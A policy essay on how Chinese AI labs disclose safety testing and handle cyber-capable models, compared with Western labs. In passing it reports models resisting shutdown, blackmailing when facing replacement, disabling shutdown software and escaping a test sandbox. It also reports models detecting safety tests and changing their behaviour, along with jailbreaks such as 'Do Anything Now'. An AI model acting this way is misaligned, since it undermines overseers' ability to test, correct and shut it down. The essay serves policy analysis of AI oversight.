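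Both writers read more into the pledge than its text contains. Most of the pledge concerns ordinary corporate security, such as encrypting customers' data, looking for weaknesses in servers, detecting tampered training data and appointing someone to be responsible. Western companies would recognise these practices, so Singer is right that the two sides agree on good management. They have not agreed on what to do about a model that is too dangerous to release, and the reason may not be political.

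CAICT's report helps to show where the agreement ends. It describes evidence on loss of control, including an OpenAI model that resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test where it faced replacement. But when it advises companies to set limits on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its example of a Chinese company setting safety requirements is Alibaba, whose requirements cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It summarises the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and does not mention thresholds or stopping.

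### What a signature shows

A signature on the Alliance pledge is very weak evidence that a company's leader fears AI could cause human extinction, because a leader who thought the idea absurd would probably have signed too. The industry ministry, CAICT's parent, guides the Alliance, and a company that depends on official goodwill has good reason to sign, particularly when the promises are mild and its competitors are signing. The first signatories included China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned.

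Zhipu's signature in Seoul is better evidence, because other Chinese companies declined the same invitation without any obvious penalty. Zhang Peng had also signed the Beijing statement on red lines two months earlier. But Zhipu was looking for customers abroad and may have wanted the standing of being the only Chinese signatory. Publishing a framework would have shown that it meant the promise, and would have cost almost nothing beside the ten billion yuan that Tang Jie later said he would spend on interpretability. Zhipu had not published one by December 2025, which suggests that the commitment was a low priority or that the company did not want to bind itself publicly just before its stock-market listing.

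Whether a lab signed has also been a poor guide to its conduct. Moonshot signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Alliance pledge, but it limited the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published a policy with risk tiers and release approvals, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. That policy is closer to what Seoul signatories promised than anything in the Alliance pledge is.

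The Alliance pledge may matter more as a precursor to regulation. Singer points out that an earlier industry pledge, which the Alliance produced in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The deepfake rules took effect in January 2023, roughly three years later. On a similar timetable, rules based on the 2024 pledge would arrive around the end of 2027. For now, binding rules have had the clearer effect. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers singled out Chinese companies for praise in December 2025 for practices the law already required, such as content labelling and incident reporting.

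CAICT has begun work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which would turn parts of the pledge into detailed requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and controls. Chinese industry standards are voluntary unless a regulator makes them a condition of something else, as the CAC did with the chatbot test. If a regulator did the same with this standard, every lab might have to appoint a safety leader and keep a risk register. Labs would still not have to withhold a dangerous model unless the drafters added that commitment, which the Alliance left out of its pledge.

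## How much safety testing Chinese labs publish, compared with Western labs

Chinese labs have published little about the dangers of their models, even though many signed a pledge to disclose potential risks. When the Future of Life Institute examined nine companies' flagship models in mid-2026, it found published assessments of biological and cyber risk for all five American companies but none of the three Chinese ones. The gap is narrower in outside tests of how the models behave.

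### SemiAnalysis's count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of Chinese safety disclosures. According to China Economic Review, it reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were four large technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five younger AI specialists (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun). For each release, the researchers looked for a published safety result that they could match to that model.

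The researchers found a model-specific safety result for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results (1.1% of releases) were available at or before launch, and the other 22 appeared afterward. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the developer had apparently published something about safety but no result for the specific model.

The 3.6% figure makes the labs look worse than a count of their most important models would. Nine companies can't have produced 857 flagships in under six years, so the total must include many small models and variants. If a lab releases a model family in eight sizes, each in a raw version and a chat version, and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest chat model, it has tested the model most likely to be dangerous. But the report covers only one of 16 releases, or about 6%.

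If 100 of the 857 releases were major models, and all 31 published safety results were for those models, 31% of major models would have a published result and 9% would have had one by launch. Even under these assumptions, which favour the companies, most major models would have launched without one.

The starting date also lowers the figure, because few developers anywhere published safety tests of language models in 2021. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its percentage can't show how much more Western labs publish. A similar count of every size and variant of Google's and Meta's open models would probably produce a lower rate than a count of their flagships.

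Companies may have tested the 813 undisclosed models privately. They must have tested some of them for the filing procedure, but the required tests omit most catastrophic risks, and labs don't have to publish their scores. A business in Brazil that downloads the weights therefore can't find out how the model did even on the tests that Chinese law requires.

### What American labs publish

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for its reviewers, is an example of detailed disclosure. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts examined whether the model could help someone make known weapons. They found it good at combining published research, but weak at tasks needing new approaches and overconfident about whether the steps it proposed would work. Anthropic concluded that the model needed safeguards at least as strong as those of its ASL-3 tier,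 which it uses for models that might help with such weapons.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers about laboratory work with those of biology PhDs, and tested the model against 15 simulated computer networks. It rated the model "High" but below "Critical" for both biological and cyber risk. The cyber rating stayed below "Critical" because GPT-5.5 could not independently build a complete working attack on well-defended real targets. Meta concluded that its model Muse Spark met its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, but posed moderate or lower risk with them. xAI published much less, giving benchmark scores for Grok 4.1 but no overall risk rating.

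Outsiders can dispute these conclusions because the companies described the tests behind them. Outsiders have no equivalent material for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu indicated that it ran its final safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-5, but gave no details of them.

Zhipu did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used CyberGym in its risk assessment of Opus 4.7, but Zhipu presented its score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about misuse, so a count of safety results would probably miss it. Chinese labs may therefore know, and even advertise, more about their models' dangerous abilities than their safety disclosures suggest.

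The American reports have serious gaps too. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. One reviewer criticised companies for presenting their products as safer than rivals' when the difference on the largest risks was marginal.

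American labs also now publish partly because the law requires it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the time they launch a new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety results for years before these laws existed, so regulation didn't create the practice. But by 2026, differences between American and Chinese disclosure partly reflected different rules, since only the American rules required companies to report on catastrophic risk.

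### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese signatories of the 2023 extinction statement.

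The table below also shows two of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company reports for its current flagship model. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks that others run on the models, as well as topics such as privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
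|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a grade boundary that the institute gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. Small changes in score between editions probably mean little, since the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer.

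The three companies that failed in July were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral and DeepSeek both publish their models' weights and reported no tests for dangerous abilities. xAI did report some, and failed partly because its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of people without their consent, including minors. Being based in China is therefore a poor explanation for a failing grade. Mistral's leaders have dismissed catastrophic risk more openly than DeepSeek's have, and French law did not keep Mistral from failing.

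Zhipu and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but each earned a C- on current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected and said it was open about misaligned behaviour in its models. Both companies therefore look much worse on what they report than on how their models behave. DeepSeek did poorly on both, so secrecy alone can't explain its grade.

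A company's index score depends heavily on what it publishes. The institute grades safety frameworks, risk assessments, whistleblowing policies and public messaging mainly from documents, and acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. If Zhipu published risk assessments as good as Anthropic's, its overall score would rise by about 0.4, roughly to Meta's level, even if it had been running those tests privately all along. Companies could also explain themselves in the questionnaire, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer it in 2026.

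The institute did try to correct for differences between countries. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each of the six areas and told them that Chinese companies might make fewer voluntary commitments because regulators expect different things of them. It still concluded that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership", and it described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

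Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure more directly, because companies earn points for revealing information whether or not it is reassuring. It covers how companies build their models, how people use them, and the risks the models pose. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, and the average was about 41. OpenAI scored 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. DeepSeek scored close to OpenAI even though OpenAI published far more about dangerous abilities, so a customer can learn little from the overall score about whether a model could help build a weapon.

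### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 without a detailed safety report. It published one that September in the supplementary material to its *Nature* paper on the model, after the journal's referees asked for more information on safety and other subjects. The report compared R1 with other models on public safety benchmarks and DeepSeek's own test questions, and included tests in many languages and under jailbreak attempts.

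DeepSeek judged R1 moderately safe on its own, about as safe as OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filters in DeepSeek's hosted service. It warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable instructions for making explosives, and that further training could remove an open model's protections. This account was unusually frank for a company that releases its model weights.

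The material mostly covered tests of whether R1 would answer harmful questions. It did not establish how much a novice could achieve with those answers. That question is harder, and American labs try to address it with expert testers. The material came out eight months after R1's launch, too late to inform people who had already built products on the model. But it shows that DeepSeek could document its safety tests in some detail when a journal it respected asked it to.

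DeepSeek may have done more testing than it has published. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks but had not released the results. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao write that the evaluation concerned risks to public safety and social stability, and that its scope and timing are unknown. Chinese officials also use "social stability" when discussing political unrest, so the evaluation could have covered engineered viruses, online dissent or both. The newspaper's report is decent evidence that DeepSeek did some testing it chose not to publish, but it gives almost no information about the quality of that testing.

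Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, gave Chang and Hsiao a commercial explanation for this secrecy. American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, whereas a Chinese company that calls its own model dangerous may find it harder to win over regulators and investors. If so, a Chinese lab could be more worried about a bad result than its public documents suggest, and the worse the result, the less reason it could have to publish it.

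DeepSeek's fundraising fits the explanation. Investors put at least 100 billion yuan into the company in autumn 2026, a few months after it failed the AI Safety Index, so its publishing nothing about frontier risks evidently did not deter them.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has published a study in which it named specific versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight. If a Chinese institute can publish such findings about a prominent Chinese company, companies could probably publish their own despite the political obstacles.

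### The companies' reply

In February 2026, industry insiders responded to Chinese companies' low grades by arguing that the companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way and that critics should not judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. Amid such criticism, more than ten countries, including the United States, Italy and India, had banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

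The reply is partly right. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and found that they use similar methods, but the foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious users, while the Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. Chinese labs do a great deal of this compliance testing. SemiAnalysis would not find it unless a company published the results, and even then a Western reviewer might give it little credit.

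Different laws and values can explain why a Chinese lab tests for separatism and a Californian lab doesn't. They are a much weaker explanation for publishing nothing about biological weapons, which are equally dangerous in both places. In its framework, TC260 has urged developers since 2025 to test regularly for loss of control, and it names biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks that need attention. A draft standard in Shanghai lists malicious software, deception, self-replication and help with such weapons as dangerous abilities, although it would require tests only for cyberattacks. So the labs disclose little even about risks that Chinese experts have urged them to examine.

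The reply would be stronger if Chinese labs were known to have large research programmes on these risks that Western critics overlook. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account from visitors to the World AI Conference in July 2026, found instead that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority in its own right. Several people the visitors met blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left labs with less computing power for testing. That could limit compute-heavy experiments with agents, but it can't explain why a lab doesn't publish the results it already has.

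CAICT's tests do not fill the gap either, because most of the reported results are anonymous, as ChinAI pointed out.

### Tests that do not depend on disclosure

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's help, especially if its weights are public. Such tests compare a secretive lab with an open one more fairly than the labs' own publications do, but they can't show what either lab did before launch.

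Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such comparison on 1 December. The firm, which ranks AI models, combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. It scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. China's chatbot standard has a similar check.

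The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and found that it would help develop software exploits and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. But it appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so its results are worth checking against those of testers elsewhere.

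Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models and reports on them every quarter. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced in May that the report for the first quarter of 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The pattern seems to have continued at DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions in an October test but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

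Chinese regulation would produce much the same pattern, because the filing rules make labs train their models to refuse bad requests but not to accept being switched off. A simpler possible cause is that refusals are easier to train than obedience to a shutdown command over a long task. If American models show the same gap between refusing bad requests and accepting shutdown, the difficulty of training is the more likely explanation, while a wider gap in Chinese models would suggest that the rules are a cause.

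A study by Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, raises doubts about many of these tests, including those Western labs publish. Neo adapted an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. It measured evaluation awareness, meaning how often a model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, nearly 80%.

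DeepSeek's low score is less reassuring than it looks, because V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fictional scenario. Neo attributed the score to weaker reasoning, which kept the model from consistently acting on what it had noticed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness only a few months earlier. A more capable DeepSeek model will probably score higher.

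The Next Web argued that evaluation awareness also undermines China's pre-launch assessments, which rely on a model behaving the same way after the test. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of loss of control than for the filing test. An invented story in which engineers plan to replace the model is much easier to recognise as a test than a question about Chinese history, which a schoolchild might also ask.

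The study also tested the models' safeguards with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. The prompt worked on V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6. All three developers work under the same national rules, so the difference must come largely from the companies' own choices. Neo estimated that V4 Pro was only three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations, while DeepSeek had released V4 Pro's weights to everyone and published no assessment of its cyber risk.

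Clement Neo, the lab's co-founder, thought the main difference between the countries was that Anthropic and other Western labs had invested heavily in studying misaligned behaviour, while Chinese labs had concentrated on scoring well on tests of ability. Despite this research, Claude recognised Neo's test more often than any Chinese model did. But the research gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing when its own published results are misleading. Outsiders cannot check a lab's results if it does not publish them.

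## How Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent handle models open to misuse

Chinese labs publish few tests of their models' dangerous abilities, but in the second half of 2026 two of them changed how they built or released a model because it could help hackers. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. Both companies then published weights that are still useful to an attacker. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship model, probably for commercial reasons.

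### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Zhipu built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, in which a lab gives a model tasks and rewards good results. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu called the model's hacking skill "emergent" and wrote that it had developed "faster than we expected".

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the model also improved more than expected at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Zhipu published scores for both skills alongside those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

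| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits for known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

The four models are almost equally good at finding flaws but differ much more at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, but improved only modestly on CyberGym. A lab that had looked only at CyberGym would have seen little reason to delay release.

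Zhipu said it would use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the launch. A small group of partners received access first, and Zhipu then opened the model to coding-plan subscribers and API customers before releasing the weights. It apparently released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the same period.

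Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed open release on safety grounds before. Moonshot had already planned a delay almost as long as Zhipu's, however. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, 11 days later.

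Zhipu announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. The technology company noze dates the upload to 25 August in its *GLM-5.3*, which would make the delay 11 days. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion. The model card gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model but no findings from the safety assessment, so users can't tell what Zhipu tested during the delay or what result would have made it wait longer.

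### Which safeguards survive a download

Zhipu told Reuters it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These measures were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as bug fixing and authorised security testing. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

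Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Zhipu acknowledged in its launch post on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, Axios reported.

The trusted-access programme therefore restricted the most dangerous functions for about two weeks. Zhipu could have extended the restriction by removing some of the ability from the model before publishing it, but later tests suggest it removed little or none. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3 at 52.1% on ExploitBench in October, close to the 54.4% Zhipu reported before the release.

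### What outside testers found

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, published the first major outside evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

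Anthropic followed with a harsher assessment on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place.

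GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, produced them in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The result fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, since Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 four months and a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is also compatible with the much larger gap in Zhipu's own scores, because those compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5.

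Anthropic sells models that compete with Zhipu's, and its chief executive has urged Washington to restrict China's access to AI chips, so it benefits if customers and officials distrust GLM. Anthropic also chose to compare GLM, which anyone can run without Zhipu's filters, with models that Anthropic safeguards itself. The comparison is unfair to Zhipu as a test of the two companies' safety teams, but it is the right one for a hospital worried about an attack, because the attacker can choose the less protected model.

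Irregular, an AI security research firm, supported the main finding in October, reporting that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks Irregular set. But better refusal training would probably not have stopped a well-organised criminal group. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, noted in July that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards (NIST 2026).

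Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, such as gaining access to one machine and then moving through a network. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. GLM-5.3 can therefore assist with a complex attack but is far less reliable than the best American model at carrying one out by itself.

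The Japanese institute has the least obvious stake in the dispute. It published its evaluation on 30 October, four weeks after reporting that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It had based that earlier conclusion on GLM-5.2. For the new evaluation, it tested GLM-5.3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scored each attempt from 0 to 16 by how much control the model's code gained.

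At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the institute traced the low score to its own test set-up. On 32 of the 41 flaws, the model had never submitted its code to the grading tool. The institute changed three settings that governed how the model received its earlier reasoning, then reran the test. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

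A regulator that accepted the first score would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than the model it replaced. Attackers also have time to try different settings, and the institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open model lacks it. The run of 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or less than $17 per flaw.

The institute measured GLM-5.3's ability, not its safeguards. It cautioned that it ran V8 on its own, without the additional barriers that protect a real browser. It also noted that all the flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations of them during training. The test therefore shows that the model can write working attack code, but not that it can break into an up-to-date computer.

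### Zhipu's case for helping defenders

Zhipu argues that keeping strong models closed leaves most defenders without them. It wrote in its launch post that an open world has open attack surfaces and so "must also have an open shield". It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

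Zhipu had some results to support this argument. It had tested the model with two universities and several security teams, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that together they verified 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Windows, macOS and Android. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in also supports the argument.

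As of 18 August, Zhipu's public register disclosed the details of only 53 flaws and kept the rest under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An embargo gives developers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. But Zhipu published the model's weights within ten days of that count, so anyone could then use the same model to search for the same flaws, many of which were probably still unfixed. A longer delay would have given developers more time to fix them.

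Reviewing the output takes work as well. CyberGym's tests produced 759 software crashes, and manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them, according to noze. A large company can pay people to check the results, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may not have the time. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can ignore the failures.

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but disagree with Zhipu about whether that benefit outweighs the risk of misuse. There is little evidence yet from real attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or so since its release, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the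 longer term, because victims often discover intrusions late and may never learn which model the intruder used.

Attackers were using other open models. In the week that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, the security firm Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. The Japanese institute also mentioned reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked.

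Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. Its clearest public response to the criticism may be its promise to release GLM-5.4's weights only after further "safety hardening".

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. This reduced the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

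The model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, the model it replaced. It scored 48 points higher on the test, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the change. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability, though the 9.5-point loss doubled the number of tasks the model failed.

General programming skill probably explains much of what remained. A model that can analyze how a large program works can often find ways it might fail, even if its developer removed every text about hacking from the training data. This fits Zhipu's experience with GLM-5.3, whose ability to exploit flaws grew faster than the company had planned. Removing texts about hacking helps, but a lab that keeps improving its model's coding should expect some of the danger to return.

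Moonshot's method suits open weights because users find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove trained refusals. But a security team that downloads K3.1 Pro to check its own code also gets the weaker model, a drawback Zhipu's approach avoids.

Zhipu trained its model to find flaws and then tried to control who could use that skill. Moonshot instead limited the skill during training and released the weights for anyone to download on 4 November, 12 days after launch.

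Moonshot had less reason to add a restriction to Kimi K3. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested the model, and it failed to exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20. Three months later the successor was much more capable, and Moonshot added a restriction.

### Alibaba and Tencent

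Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It did not release the weights, which makes the model harder to misuse, whether or not that was the reason.

There is no good evidence that Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed for safety reasons. Alibaba has long sold access to its largest models through its cloud business while giving smaller ones away, and publishing Qwen4-Max would let other cloud companies sell the same product. Some press coverage in August described Qwen3.8-Max as an open-weight model, which would be an exception to this practice. If Alibaba did open that model and then kept its successor closed, it may have thought the newer model was more dangerous, or it may have wanted to earn money from a model that could finally compete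 with American ones.

Alibaba had less cause for alarm about Qwen3.8-Max than Zhipu had about GLM-5.3. In Zhipu's tests, Qwen3.8-Max completed 26 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, a fifth as many as GLM-5.3. If Alibaba published a comparable score for Qwen4-Max and explained how it decides which weights to release, outsiders could better judge whether those decisions are based on safety or commercial interests. A company that withholds a model for safety has good reason to say so, because customers and regulators would probably approve.

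Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, which looks for flaws in software, took part in Zhipu's trials of GLM-5.3. This is Tencent's best-documented contribution, and it shows that the company has people who can judge whether a model is dangerous to computer systems and was willing to let them examine a competitor's product. It is unclear whether they have comparable influence over the release of Tencent's own models.

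### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar decision with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive use. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

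Zhipu clearly had Anthropic's example in mind when it promised to widen access through a "consistent and responsible process", wording that echoed Anthropic's. Wagner called the plan a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

The main difference between the two schemes is that Zhipu ended by publishing the weights, so it can no longer cut off an attacker, while Anthropic kept its model on its own servers and still can. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. It continued to restrict Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards.

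Anthropic's restriction also helped only for a limited time, because it could not stop other companies from building similar models. It gave defenders a head start of less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Future head starts may be shorter. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

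The difference between five months and two weeks still matters, because software companies need time to confirm a flaw, write a fix and persuade customers to install it, and hospitals and power companies are often slow to update. But Anthropic's partners had already been working for months when Zhipu released its model, so an extra month of delay would have brought less benefit in August than it did in April.

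### Who decided

No published Chinese rule required Zhipu to delay GLM-5.3. Pressure from officials is a more plausible reason for the delay. Officials had been discussing controls on powerful models with Zhipu and other companies since June. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent, and named GLM-5.2 as one of the models that had raised the question. A company in Zhipu's position could reasonably hope that a voluntary delay would make a compulsory one less likely.

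The details fit a voluntary delay better than an official order. Zhipu set its own short deadline, presented the delay as its own decision and copied the form of its restrictions from an American competitor. The company most likely chose to wait after seeing its test results, with possible regulation as a further incentive. Publicity may have been another motive, since delaying a model on safety grounds suggests that it is powerful, but Zhipu's shares fell 3.6% on the first day, according to KrASIA.

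Moonshot made its decision before the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code. The proposal came on 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro's launch, and a lab has to choose its training material much earlier than that. Moonshot may have heard that the proposal was coming. The chatbot standard would not have required the change, since it has no questions about malware.

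Moonshot also had its own reasons. Kimi K3 had embarrassed the company in August by bypassing a test sandbox, and investors in its possible Hong Kong listing might worry that a major attack would lead to legal claims.

Export registration would not have prevented Alibaba from publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it within days. Officials could have asked Alibaba to withhold the weights during the talks that began in June, but the company's commercial interest alone is enough to explain why it withheld them.

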